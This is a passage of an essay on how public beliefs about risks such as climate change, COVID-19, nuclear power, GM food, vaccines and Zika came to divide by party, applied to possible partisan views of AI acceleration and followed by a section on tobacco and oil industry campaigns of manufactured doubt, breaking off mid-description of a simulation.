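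Climate change was also part of a wider realignment. Deborah Guber's *A Cooling Climate for Change* (2013) compares Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010, and finds similar partisan patterns in concern about other environmental problems. Once voters had learned to associate environmental concern with the Democrats, they did not need a separate cue for each problem. Voters can likewise divide over a new question along the same lines as an older one that it resembles. If politicians treat AI acceleration as another argument about regulating business, voters already know which side they are on.

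### When the other party's leaders are the messengers

McCright and Dunlap inferred the influence of leaders from patterns in public opinion, while Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, measured leaders' cues directly. They combined nearly 200 polls into a record of climate scepticism from 1986 to 2014 and used software to track party cues and other possible influences in news coverage. Changes in scepticism, including among Republicans, were associated with cues from party leaders, most strongly with those from Democrats.

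Republicans became more sceptical after hearing Democrats endorse climate science. According to Big Think's summary of the research, the cues consistently came before the changes in opinion, and changes in opinion did not predict later cues. That makes it less likely that Democratic politicians were merely responding to Republican doubts. Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Participants read a statement about the scientific consensus along with a cue from a Republican or a Democrat, and the results supported the same conclusion.

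In an essay for the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research centre in California, the two researchers argue that Republicans overwhelmingly heard about the dangers of climate change from politicians whose party and ideology they opposed. They think party leaders can repel their opponents' followers as well as persuade their own. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* on the subject, they also dispute the usual emphasis on industry-backed misinformation, which they say rarely reached the public directly. Indirect influence is harder to rule out, because contrarian arguments could have persuaded Republican politicians, who then passed them on to voters.

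The yearly Gallup figures do not fit a simple backlash against Al Gore, who became the best-known advocate of climate action with his 2006 documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2007. The share of Republicans who believed in the effects of warming rose from 41% in 2005 to 46% in March 2007, after the film came out. The steepest fall came between March 2008 and March 2009, from 42% to 32%, as Barack Obama won the presidency and took office. Republicans may have been reacting against a Democratic president. They were also hearing more from conservative politicians and industry lobbyists, who stepped up their opposition once Obama showed that he was open to climate policy. The recession probably contributed too, since belief also fell among Democrats.

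The backlash finding still matters for AI. If Democratic politicians became the main people warning that AI is speeding up its own development, Republican voters could turn against the claim even if no Republican leader had denied it. The same could happen among Democratic voters if Republican politicians took up the warning.

### COVID-19 in early 2020

In the first weeks of 2020, it was unclear which party would worry more about the new coronavirus. Some of the earliest alarm came from the right. In late January, Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, urged the Trump administration to stop travel from China, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, devoted his podcast to the outbreak. In late February, Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House, walked through San Francisco's Chinatown and encouraged people to visit. Because the disease came from China and the first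 proposed remedy was to close borders, fighting it could easily have become a conservative cause.

Trump's administration, by contrast, was comparing the virus to seasonal flu and declaring it under control as early as January 2020, according to *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes in the early stages* (Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky, 2021). *Elusive consensus* (Green, Edgerton and colleagues, 2020) found that messages to the public from members of both chambers of Congress polarized along party lines early in the crisis. Democrats emphasised health, while Republicans talked more about China and business. *Meaningful messaging* (Box-Steffensmeier and Moses, 2021) found clear partisan differences in the tone of Congress members' social media posts, and found that tone affected how far the posts spread.

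Shana Gadarian and two other political scientists surveyed 3,000 American adults on March 20–23, 2020. The World Health Organization had declared a pandemic less than two weeks earlier, and several states were beginning to shut down. They compared Democrats and Republicans after adjusting for age, sex, race, marital status, income, education, state and how rural the respondent's county was.

| Behaviour in response to COVID-19 | All adults | Democrats minus Republicans (95% confidence interval) |
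| --- | --- | --- |
| Sought information about it | 55% | 19 points (15 to 24) |
| Avoided contact with others | 66% | 17 points (13 to 22) |
| Quarantined themselves | 36% | 12 points (7 to 16) |
| Avoided gatherings | 77% | 12 points (8 to 16) |
| Washed their hands more | 85% | 9 points (6 to 12) |

Party usually mattered more than social class. People earning $150,000 a year were 8 points more likely to avoid contact than people earning $50,000, but that difference could have been due to chance. Travel was an exception, as income made a 15-point difference to whether people had changed their plans and party made a 6-point difference. When a statistical method was used to pick the most useful predictors from a long list, it selected being a Democrat for 31 of the survey's 38 behaviours and opinions. The next most frequent choice, having only a high-school education, was selected for 17.

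Democrats were also more worried than Republicans and believed that more people had died. In a separate, nationally representative sample, *Prevention is political* found that party predicted how much risk people saw for themselves and others, and how many precautions they took.

Survey answers can exaggerate such differences. Democrats may overstate how much they stayed home, and Republicans may understate it, because they know what their side expects. Phone records are harder to fake. *Polarization and Public Health* (Allcott, Boxell and colleagues, 2020) used location data from a large sample of smartphones and found that people in more Republican areas did less social distancing, even after controlling for public policy, population density and local cases and deaths. Its survey also found significant partisan gaps in how severe people expected the pandemic to become.

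The partisan division persisted as people gained experience of the disease. In *A tale of two pandemics*, Fan, Orhun and Turjeman (2023) combined phone data with 13,334 survey responses from April 2020 to February 2021 and found that the gap lasted throughout, even among people at heightened risk of dying.

### Canada, where the leaders agreed

Merkley, who had studied American climate cues with Stecula, worked with five colleagues to find out whether Canada's parties had split over COVID-19. The team collected 33,142 tweets from the accounts of 292 members of the federal parliament, and read and classified the 1,260 that mentioned the virus. Members of all three main national parties promoted distancing and handwashing in roughly equal proportions. Between January 1 and March 28, no member of any party tweeted that people were exaggerating the danger or spread misinformation about the virus.

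Merkley and colleagues found a similar consensus among the public. In a survey of 2,499 Canadians on April 2–6, supporters of the Liberals, the Conservatives and the New Democratic Party did not differ significantly in how seriously they took the virus or how much distancing they reported, after the researchers adjusted for demographics and left-right ideology. Across 87 municipalities, the Conservative share of the vote also did not predict how much people searched Google for "coronavirus."

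The Canadian study adjusted for ideology, which removes part of any difference between parties, and the American survey did not. Canadian party differences were very small even without the adjustment, so it can't explain most of the contrast with the United States. Canadian politicians may also have agreed because their voters already did, in which case the public influenced its leaders. The study covers only the first weeks of the pandemic, before lockdowns had done much economic damage. For those weeks, it is good evidence that a frightening disease and disruptive precautions need not divide the public by party.

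### How long each division took

The two American cases compare as follows:

| | Climate change | COVID-19 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First clear split among leaders | After the November 1994 election | January 2020 |
| First gap of about 20 points in the public | March 2005 (22 points, on whether warming's effects had begun) | By March 20–23, 2020 (19 points, on seeking information) |
| Time between | About 10 years | About 2 months |

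Both starting dates involve judgement. Conservative groups were fighting climate science in the early 1990s, and counting from then would lengthen the climate case by a few years. In January 2020 the Trump administration was playing down the virus but some Republicans were not, so February would also be a reasonable start for COVID-19. The end points also differ, because the climate figure is a simple difference in belief, while the COVID-19 figure is an adjusted difference in behaviour that researchers may have detected some time after it appeared. These problems are far too small to explain the gap between ten years and two months.

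### Other explanations for the divisions

The partisan differences did not change when Gadarian and colleagues accounted for the number of cases and deaths in each respondent's county. They checked this because Democrats are more likely to live in big cities, some of which the virus hit first, so Democrats may have had more reason to worry. Partisan differences also remained when the researchers accounted for local measures such as business closures, although that test covered only about two-thirds of respondents because the policy data left out rural areas.

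Local outbreaks changed people's behaviour, but how much depended partly on politics. Besley and Dray (2022), in *Pandemic responsiveness*, used county data from about 20 million American smartphones and found that a 1% rise in new cases went with a 3% rise in the intensity of distancing. The response was stronger in counties that leaned Democratic. *Political Beliefs and Legitimacy of Government Restrictions During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that, among 6,383 American adults, party predicted how threatening people found the virus better than losing a job or wages did.

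Prior values explain more of the division in beliefs than local exposure does. In Canada, consistently right-wing people scored 0.71 on a scale of how serious they thought the virus was, and consistently left-wing people scored 0.87, even though no politician was telling them to disagree. In the United States, conservatives who dislike regulation had reason to resist both lockdowns and limits on carbon emissions. Such values may be why people accept some cues more readily than others.

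Values alone poorly predict which party will be more afraid of a disease. Under Obama, Republicans were more worried than Democrats about Ebola, which, like COVID-19, came from abroad and raised the question of closing borders. Yet in 2009, also under Obama, Republicans were less likely to be vaccinated against swine flu, especially if they followed right-wing media closely. In Gadarian's March 2020 survey, Republicans favoured restrictions on international travel much more than Democrats did, but worried less about COVID-19 itself. Someone who knew only Republicans' values in January 2020 could have predicted their view of border closures but not their view of the risk, which the president's cues explain much better.

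The evidence on the media's role is mixed. If outlets such as Fox News carried Trump's message to Republicans, controlling for what people watched should have reduced the partisan differences in Gadarian's survey, but it did not. In a Tinbergen Institute discussion paper, Magnus and his co-authors concluded that social pressure shapes American opinion on climate change much more than the media do. In their model, even a complete Republican takeover of the news would not reduce belief in climate change in Democratic counties. Cues may travel through friends, family and colleagues as much as through the news, which would weaken the second step of Zaller's account and make the fourth more important.

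Arguments can persuade partisans even when their party's leader disagrees. In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand (2023) gave American partisans arguments and evidence about a range of policies, sometimes along with the news that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position. The leader's position changed people's attitudes, but the arguments still changed them about as much as they did when participants heard nothing from the leader. The two effects seem to have added together, contrary to a stronger reading of cue theory, which holds that partisans stop listening to arguments once their leader has spoken.

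This result is evidence that a partisan gap need not mean closed minds. If Republicans and Democrats respond similarly to the same argument, they may disagree mainly because they have heard different arguments, or heard them with different cues. But the experiment showed everyone both the arguments and the cues, whereas in ordinary life people can avoid an argument by changing the channel. It also measured attitudes to policies rather than beliefs about facts. A well-supported finding about AI acceleration could still persuade people whose leaders reject it, if it reaches them.

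### What predicts the speed

Three differences could explain why COVID-19 divided Americans so much faster than climate change did: how prominent the issue was, how much the remedy burdened each person, and how directly the president was involved. Their effects can't be cleanly separated using only two cases, but other evidence helps distinguish them.

Heavy news coverage spreads party leaders' cues faster, whether the leaders agree or disagree. The climate split in Congress spread slowly while the subject was out of the news. Coverage took off in 2004, and the partisan gap passed 20 points the next year. In March 2020 the pandemic crowded almost everything else out of public attention, including in Canada, where politicians' tweets about the environment and immigration dropped sharply but no partisan gap over the pandemic appeared. AI acceleration has mostly been a subject for specialists,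 so the partisan gap in beliefs about it could stay small for some time even if politicians disagree.

There is less evidence than one might expect that opinion divided faster on COVID-19 than on climate change because of the personal burden. Avoiding other people is a considerable sacrifice, whereas most Americans paid little for climate policy in the years when opinion divided. But if burden explained the speed, the parties should have divided most over the most demanding precautions. The largest gap in Gadarian's survey was over looking for information, which takes almost no effort, and the gap over self-quarantine was smaller. Canadians faced similar burdens and did not divide. Burden may matter mainly because it gives some politicians a reason to deny a problem whose remedy their supporters would hate. Politicians would then have more reason to dispute a finding about AI if it led to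 higher taxes or the loss of popular tools than if it led only to audits of AI companies.

A president's involvement looks like the best predictor of whether beliefs divide by party. A president can send a cue to both parties at once, attracting supporters and repelling opponents. Trump played down COVID-19 from the start, and the public divided within weeks. Republican belief in climate change fell fastest in the year a Democrat who favoured action won the White House. National politics also seems to outweigh local policy, since the partisan differences in Gadarian's survey remained after the researchers accounted for local measures. However, there are few presidents to compare, and each episode has other possible causes.

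By 2020, Americans had also become more hostile to the opposing party than they were in the 1990s, and party had become more closely tied to other parts of their identity. Any new issue would probably have divided them faster than climate change did, whatever the president said. Beliefs about AI are forming under these later conditions, so they would probably take less than ten years to divide. A split as fast as the one over COVID-19 becomes more plausible if AI dominates the news while a president takes a side on the evidence itself. Trump's September 2026 posts on AI may have begun to meet that condition.

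## Why the side that fears a technology can change

Some of the earliest American alarm about COVID-19 came from Republicans, but within weeks Democrats were the more worried party. Issue ownership here means the association of a concern with one party or faction, though political scientists often use the term more narrowly, for the party that voters trust to handle a problem. An experiment and the histories of three technologies suggest that chance events early on help decide which party owns a fear, along with the parties' values. Once a party owns it, the fear can look like a natural result of those values.

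### Ten parallel worlds

*Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the same parties would divide the same way if opinion could form more than once. The researchers randomly assigned 2,271 American Democrats and Republicans to ten separate groups, which they called worlds. Participants took turns saying whether they agreed with each of 20 statements, chosen because people had few existing opinions on them and the parties differed little.

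In eight of the worlds, participants could see which party had been more likely to agree with a statement so far. It appeared in blue if Democrats were ahead, red if Republicans were, and purple if they were level. Each new answer updated the display for the next person. In the other two worlds, participants saw nothing about earlier answers. Nobody knew that other worlds existed.

If values decided which party liked a statement, the same party should have liked it in every world. When participants had no information about earlier answers, the two parties differed by about 8 to 10 percentage points on the average statement, and no single difference was statistically significant. When participants had that information, the gap was 21 points among people who identified weakly with their party and 29 among those who identified strongly.

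The parties also swapped sides from one world to another on 13 of the 20 statements. For example, Democrats favoured a statement about students' character more than Republicans did in one world, but less in four others. Between any two of the eight worlds, the party more likely to agree with a statement differed 49% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The count of 13 probably leaves out small differences, because reversals on only 13 statements could not produce a rate that high.

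A little conformity was enough to produce these divisions. People sided with the majority of their party's earlier participants 62% of the time when they could see which way the parties leaned, and 51% of the time when they could not. This small effect accumulates because each answer can influence later ones. Suppose the first Democrat to see a statement agrees with it and the first Republican disagrees, each for private reasons. The next person sees the statement in blue text, which shows that Democrats have been more likely to agree. An undecided Democrat is now slightly more likely to agree and an undecided Republican slightly more likely to disagree, and each such answer helps keep the text blue.

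At least two of the statements concerned AI. One was about robot lawyers, which Democrats supported and Republicans opposed in one of the worlds. Another proposed using AI to spot online criminals, which Michael Macy, who led the study, said Democrats favoured in one world and Republicans in another (Krisch, 2019, *Political Polarization Driven by Chance, Not Ideology*). Both statements are about how people should use AI, so neither tests whether the parties could swap sides on a factual claim, such as whether AI is speeding up its own development.

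### How much chance decided

Macy and his colleagues ran a second experiment as a game, with 2,310 people and the same statements. Before giving their own opinion, participants had to choose an explanation for their party's position and predict which party would be more likely to agree, with a chance to win $100. The researchers expected the game to make earlier participants' answers more influential, but it made them less so. People started to think about why a statement might appeal to one party, and 38% of their predictions went against those earlier answers.

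The table shows how well two things predicted the final division between the parties. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means perfect prediction.

| Predictor of the final division | Survey | Prediction game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Division among the first ten people to answer | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Division in the worlds without influence | 0.18 | 0.69 |

Macy and colleagues give the 0.18 as 0.43 elsewhere in the paper, but both figures are well below 0.67. The first ten people mattered more than the statement's own appeal to each party in the survey, but less in the game. Chance therefore has the most influence when people follow their side without thinking much about the issue, as many voters will when they meet a claim about AI research.

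The experiments may exaggerate the role of chance in real politics. Participants saw which party was ahead but not by how much, so a lead of one answer looked the same as a lead of 40 points. The researchers defend this as realistic because people often know which party backs something without knowing how popular it is. A larger difference is that the first people to speak in politics are senators, company founders and television hosts, who have donors and earlier positions to consider, rather than people chosen at random. The experiments also left out news coverage and arguments between participants, which could have strengthened the cascades. The researchers accept that deep religious and cultural commitments shape opinion on issues such as abortion.

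A single prominent politician can still reverse a party's position. In 1971 Richard Nixon, a Republican president, imposed wage and price controls, and ordinary Republicans abruptly switched to supporting them. Macy and colleagues take this example from John Zaller, whose account of leaders' cues also explains why the early movers in their own work matter.

### Nuclear power

Both parties supported nuclear power in its early years in the United States. Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican, promoted peaceful uses of the atom in 1953, and Democrats in Congress pressed for more reactors. Organised opposition grew in the 1970s, largely within the environmental movement, but did not yet follow party lines neatly. After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, Jerry Brown, the Democratic governor of California, spoke at a large anti-nuclear rally in Washington, while President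 Jimmy Carter, also a Democrat, continued to support nuclear power.

*Culturally Antagonistic Memes and the Zika Virus* (Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues, 2017) attributes the collapse of the American nuclear industry in the 1980s to public fear. Costs also mattered, and utilities had begun cancelling orders before the accident at Three Mile Island. But the fear took hold on the side that worried about pollution and distrusted large companies, and Democrats became the more sceptical party.

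Other countries divided differently. France made nuclear power its main source of electricity, and Kahan and colleagues cite national pride in the technology. The French Communist Party has long supported it, although one might expect a left-wing party to distrust a technology run by large organisations. In Germany, where the Greens had led the opposition to nuclear power, the centre-right chancellor Angela Merkel ordered a faster phase-out after the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

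American support for nuclear power has recently risen in both parties. In 2020, the Pew Research Center found that 53% of Republicans and 37% of Democrats favoured building more nuclear plants. By 2025, those figures had risen to 69% and 52%. A majority of Democrats now approved, but the gap between the parties had barely changed, from 16 points to 17.

The parties in Congress have moved closer together on nuclear power. In 2024 the Senate voted 88 to 2 for a bill to speed up the licensing of new reactors, and Joe Biden signed it. Many Democrats had come to see nuclear power as part of the debate about climate change, where its lack of carbon emissions is an advantage. The basic hazards of reactors had changed much less than the context in which Democrats discussed nuclear power. An issue can therefore become less partisan when people connect it to a different problem, but voters may be slower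 than their leaders to drop the old association.

### Genetically modified food

Genetically modified food shows that people can disagree strongly about a technology without dividing along party lines. In a 2014 Pew survey, 57% of American adults said such food was generally unsafe, while 88% of the members of a large American scientific association said it was safe. When Pew asked two years later whether it was worse for people's health than other food, 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats said yes.

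Activists had given the parties plenty of chances to divide over labels for genetically modified food. California voters narrowly rejected mandatory labels in 2012, after food and biotechnology companies spent more than $40 million opposing them. Vermont passed its own labelling law in 2014. Congress replaced it with a weaker national standard in 2016, and Barack Obama signed the bill.

Fear of GM food did not become tied to either party. The usual proposal was to label the food, which threatened few people's way of life, and politicians from farm states in both parties had reason to protect growers. Concern about unnatural food also appeals to people with very different politics. Kahan and colleagues add that Americans mostly do not notice GM ingredients, although about 75% of supermarket products contain them, and prefer to leave decisions about them to experts.

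In France and several other European countries, the dispute was much more bitter. The first shipments of GM soya reached Europe in 1996, the same year that the British government acknowledged that mad cow disease had probably infected people. European consumers had just learned to distrust official assurances about food. American consumers had no such recent experience when they were offered much the same technology.

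Attitudes to nuclear power and GM food count against the idea that one party trusts science more than the other. The Cultural Cognition Project calls that idea the "right-wing anti-science" thesis and holds instead that particular issues divide people. Republicans have viewed nuclear power more favourably than Democrats have, accepted climate science less, and held almost identical views on GM food. A general attitude to scientists would not produce all three results.

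The history of GM food also shows that public opinion can stay far from expert opinion for years without dividing along party lines, and the same could happen with AI.

### Vaccines

Until recently, American parties differed little over childhood vaccines. The table gives the share of each party's supporters who told Pew that vaccination should be compulsory. Pew asked about childhood vaccination in general in 2009 and 2014, and about requirements for attending public school from 2019, so the first two rows are not strictly comparable with the rest.

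| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2009 | 71% | 71% | 0 points |
| 2014 | 76% | 65% | 11 points |
| 2019 | 86% | 79% | 7 points |
| 2023 | 85% | 57% | 28 points |
| 2025 | 86% | 52% | 34 points |

The vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV) caused a political fight well before the others did. HPV is a common sexually transmitted infection that can cause cervical cancer. American regulators approved the vaccine in 2006. In 2007 and 2008, legislators in dozens of states defeated proposals to require it for school, in a dispute over its safety and what it implied about teenage sex.

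Like HPV, hepatitis B spreads through sex and can cause cancer. Yet nearly every state had added the hepatitis B vaccine to its school requirements only a few years before the fight over the HPV vaccine. During that fight, more than 90% of children were being vaccinated against hepatitis B.

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Framing by Political Advocacy Groups May Jeopardize Public Understanding of Zika* attributes the contrast to how people first heard of each vaccine. Public health agencies approved the hepatitis B requirement, and most parents learned about the vaccine from their child's doctor and could see that families like theirs were accepting it. The manufacturer of the HPV vaccine wanted to establish itself before a competitor's product arrived, so it campaigned for state legislatures to require the vaccine. Parents heard about it in political news, where some commentators called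 it the "slut shot".

The contrast is suggestive, although the two cases differ in other ways. Hepatitis B also spreads through blood and from mother to baby, so its link to sex is less prominent. The HPV vaccine was at first only for girls and arrived when American politics had become more hostile. Still, the manufacturer's decision led politicians to vote on a matter that officials had usually handled quietly.

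In 2007, it was not obvious which political side would oppose the HPV vaccine. That year Rick Perry, the conservative Republican governor of Texas, ordered it for schoolgirls, and legislators from his own party helped to overturn the order. Some commentators on the right attacked the vaccine as a company's attempt to use girls as test subjects for a monopoly. Liberals mostly defended the vaccine, though they might have been expected to make that complaint about a drug company.

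The large divide over vaccines came after COVID-19. The Trump administration had paid for much of the rapid development of the new vaccines, so Republicans could have claimed them as their own. In September 2020, weeks before the presidential election, Pew found that 58% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans said they would probably or definitely take one. By February 2021, with Biden in office, the figures were 83% and 56%, including people who had already had a dose. Vaccine mandates from employers and governments then tied the subject to personal freedom. Republican support for school vaccine requirements fell by 27 points between 2019 and 2025, while Democratic support stayed level.

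Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the country's best-known critic of vaccines, came from a famous Democratic family and sought the Democratic presidential nomination in 2023. He endorsed Donald Trump in 2024 and became his health secretary the next year. In January 2026 the federal government announced a shorter list of vaccines recommended for all children. It kept the HPV vaccine, with one dose instead of two or three, but dropped the hepatitis B vaccine. The hepatitis B vaccine had once avoided controversy, but it was now part of a partisan dispute over federal health policy.

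### Attaching Zika to older quarrels

We cannot tell from the history of the HPV vaccine whether the political language around it caused the division. Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues tested that possibility with a newer risk, the Zika virus, which is spread mainly by mosquitoes and can cause severe birth defects when it infects pregnant women. In the spring of 2016, Zika was in the news but had not divided Americans by ideology or religion, though advocacy groups had begun to connect it with illegal immigration or climate change.

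The researchers gave each of 2,400 American adults one of three news stories about Zika, all with the same accurate health advice. One story discussed only public health, another opened with a group's warning that global warming could spread the virus, and the third opened with a warning that immigrants could. The researchers then measured how worried people were about Zika, on a scale where 0 is roughly the sample average and each point is one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary).

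Kahan groups people by values, not party. Egalitarian communitarians tend to worry about climate change, and hierarchical individualists tend to worry about immigration.

| News story | Egalitarian communitarians | Hierarchical individualists | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public health only | 0.25 | −0.20 | 0.45 |
| Global warming | 0.25 | −0.49 | 0.75 |
| Immigration | −0.05 | 0.16 | −0.21 |

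(The differences come from unrounded scores.) The global-warming story made hierarchical individualists less worried, which widened the gap. The immigration story made them more worried and egalitarian communitarians less worried, so hierarchical individualists became the more worried group. Readers' concern about the same virus depended partly on which political dispute the opening paragraphs brought to mind.

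The stories also affected what people believed. People slightly above average in scientific understanding were 27 percentage points more likely to say, wrongly, that Europe had a Zika outbreak if the story's alarm suited their group's outlook. Kahan and colleagues interpret this as people using their knowledge to protect their identity. There is reason for caution, because later studies failed to reproduce Kahan's similar result with numerical problems.

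The experiment is good evidence that an old dispute can change who worries about a new risk, but much weaker evidence that the parties would have divided. The groups already differed after the story about public health alone, and by more than they did after the immigration story. The stories did not affect support for policies against Zika, perhaps because most people already favoured them. The researchers also could not reproduce the pattern when they sorted participants by left-right politics instead of cultural values.

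### What decides who owns a risk

The first prominent advocates matter because others learn from them which side a concern belongs to. In Macy's survey, ten ordinary people were often enough to establish this. A president or a well-known campaigner can have the same effect on millions, as Nixon did with price controls. But early speakers do not always determine which side takes up a concern. Perry failed to make HPV vaccination a Republican cause, and Republican warnings about COVID-19 did not keep Republicans more worried than Democrats.

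The proposed remedy can also change which side fears a technology. Requiring the HPV vaccine for school turned medical advice into a question of parental authority. Labeling GM food imposed much less on people, and no comparable partisan gap appeared. People who dislike a proposed remedy have a reason to doubt the risk, whether through identity-protective cognition or because they suspect campaigners of exaggerating to get what they want.

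When an issue becomes linked to an existing political dispute, one side tends to be receptive to it and the other to oppose it. Some Democrats found nuclear power more appealing when they saw it as part of the response to climate change. The Zika experiment is the clearest evidence of this influence because the health advice stayed the same while the dispute linked to it changed.

These influences overlap, and the histories do not show which is strongest. An advocate usually already has a preferred remedy and old enemies. Kahan and colleagues argue that public agencies should therefore reach people before they form opinions, through communicators within different groups. Their advice is more persuasive for a new risk than for one where people's views already signal their party, although they did not test it in the Zika experiment.

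### AI as a "wild card"

In 2017, before most voters had used a chatbot, Dan Kahan told Axios that more conservative people were slightly more concerned about the risks of AI (*Could robots make us even more polarized?*). But he called AI a "wild card" and did not think its politics were worth worrying about yet.

Hans Noel, a political scientist at Georgetown University, told Axios that new issues usually either get drawn into partisan or ideological debates or fail to excite anyone. Both men thought it was hard to predict who would take which side if AI became partisan. Noel said this was because any new policy could create winners and losers in both parties.

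Kahan was right to be cautious, since Republicans and Democrats have since switched places in which party is more concerned about AI. It would have been a mistake in 2017 to assume that conservatives were naturally more afraid of it. A slight leaning among people who have barely thought about a subject can disappear once they associate it with particular leaders, remedies and familiar opponents.

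Values also limit which side can comfortably take up a risk as its cause, so the outcome is not random. A party that opposes regulation will find it hard to warn about a danger whose only proposed remedy is a powerful regulator. People who distrust large companies have reason to worry about a technology that a few large companies control. In Kahan's earlier nanotechnology experiment, balanced information alone divided people along such lines. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* reports that beliefs about AI's economic effects already tend to follow political divisions.

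This objection is strong when everyone has the same remedy in mind, but weaker while the remedy is undecided, because each party has several values to draw on. Conservatives can fear AI as a threat to parents, religious life or national security, or because they distrust the people who run technology companies. Liberals can welcome it for its benefits to medical research and public services. The HPV vaccine debate shows how flexible the parties can be, with some conservatives attacking a monopoly and many liberals defending a drug company's product.

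Whether people accept evidence of AI acceleration could therefore depend as much on the remedy proposed as on who presents the evidence. A federal agency that could stop companies from training new models would suit Democrats better than Republicans. A requirement to let outside auditors inspect a company's data would be easier for both to accept, and stricter protection against foreign theft of AI models might appeal more to Republicans. The same measurement could support all three proposals, but voters may judge the measurement by whichever proposal they hear first.

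The party more worried about AI could also be less likely to believe that AI is speeding up its own development. A party that celebrates AI might welcome the evidence as proof of American success, while its more worried opponents dismiss it as company advertising.

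## Industry campaigns to cast doubt, and what AI companies gain from being believed

People who dismiss evidence of AI acceleration as company advertising can point to industries that have misled the public before. Manufactured doubt is an organised effort by a group with a stake in the outcome to make evidence look less settled than it is. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies are the best-documented cases, because lawsuits, leaks and journalists have exposed their internal documents.

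The evidence about smoking and climate change threatened the companies that disputed it, whereas much of the evidence of AI acceleration comes from AI companies themselves. Some businesses gain when people believe this evidence, and others gain when people doubt it.

### The methods of the tobacco and oil companies

In December 1952, *Reader's Digest* ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton", and the next year a team of doctors reported that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) recounts how the heads of six large American tobacco companies then hired the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the firm's head, John Hill, persuaded them that supporting science would be better than shunning it.

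Tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee and announced it in January 1954 with a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. The advertisement described the link between smoking and cancer as "a theory". Its text is in *Jan. 4, 1954*, a page in the University of California's archive of tobacco documents.

Funding research let the industry influence which questions scientists asked. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) used internal papers to examine the part that tobacco lawyers played in choosing projects. Brandt (2012), in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest*, argues that the whole campaign depended on giving university scientists a conflict of interest. (Whether a funder also changes what researchers conclude, the funding effect, is a separate question.)

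The industry also publicised results selectively. In 1954 the committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable studies and questioned the others. Many of the favourable studies were genuine work by independent scientists.

Promoting dissenting experts was central to a plan that the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association, drew up after the Kyoto climate conference. Walker (1998) circulated the draft, *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan*, written by a team that included staff from Exxon, Chevron and several conservative groups. The team wanted to recruit and train five scientists who had not been prominent in the climate debate, and to brief science writers in the 20 largest media markets. The media programme would cost $600,000 plus advertising. A new "data center" on climate science,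 with up to 20 respected scientists as advisers, would cost another $5 million over at least two years.

The team planned to judge its success by polling the public before and after the campaign, and by measuring the share of news articles that raised questions about climate science. The draft shows what the team intended, but not how much of it they carried out.

The fourth method was to demand certainty. The line "Doubt is our product" appears in a 1969 memo from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, which SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* reproduces in part. In a 1972 memo that SourceWatch also quotes, Fred Panzer, a publicist at the industry's Tobacco Institute, described its strategy as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". The companies only had to keep asking for proof that no single study could supply; they did not have to show that cigarettes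 were safe.

Tobacco companies were still casting doubt on evidence in the 2010s, when the British government proposed plain packaging for cigarettes. *Representation and Misrepresentation of Scientific Evidence in Contemporary Tobacco Regulation* found that two companies judged the published studies by "unrealistic and perfectionist criteria", ignored how consistently the studies agreed, and left out relevant research by their own industry.

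A demand for better evidence can also be sincere. *The science of spin* (Goldberg and Vandenberg, 2021) lists 28 tactics from five cases, including tobacco, coal and sugar, to help people recognise manufactured doubt. All five groups attacked the design of studies, recruited reputable supporters, misrepresented data, used exaggerated language and sought influence over government. The list is much better for describing a campaign than for identifying one, because the cases were all groups already known for deception. Honest critics also attack study designs, and including them for comparison would have shown which tactics are distinctive.

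### What ExxonMobil's own scientists projected

Comparing what a company knew with what it told the public gives better evidence of bad faith. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) collects every known projection of global temperature that scientists at Exxon, and later ExxonMobil, reported between 1977 and 2003. The 16 projections come from seven internal memos and five peer-reviewed papers. The company's scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of them and took the other four from outside research.

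The researchers compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019. Ten of the 16 matched within the margin of error, or 10 of 12 when they counted each graph or table once instead of each scenario, so they put the accuracy at 63% to 83%. The average projected warming was 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, about the same as in projections by university and government scientists.

In 2000, ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that we lacked "sufficient scientific understanding of climate change to make reasonable predictions". In 2013, his successor, Rex Tillerson, was still stressing uncertainty about the main causes of climate change.

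Exxon's climate projections agreed with those of independent scientists at the time, while its executives described the science as too uncertain to use. This is more damaging than the projections' later accuracy, which Exxon's scientists could not have known in 1982. The company did not keep all of this secret, since some of the projections appeared in journals. Two of the three researchers who studied the projections have given expert help in lawsuits against fossil-fuel companies, but readers can check the graphs for themselves.

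The same comparison would be the best test of an AI company. If a developer told the public that acceleration was uncertain when its own researchers had measured it clearly, or the reverse, its internal records would show the discrepancy. Outsiders rarely see such records, but METR had access to Anthropic's data in 2026.

### How true results can mislead

Historians can show that the tobacco industry selected results, but it is harder to show how much the selection mattered, because smoking was already part of everyday life and tobacco companies also gave politicians money. Weatherall and colleagues therefore built a computer model in which selection is the only thing that changes.

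In the model, scientists compare two treatments. Everyone knows that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B is slightly better, but at first nobody knows whether it is better or worse. The simulation runs in rounds:

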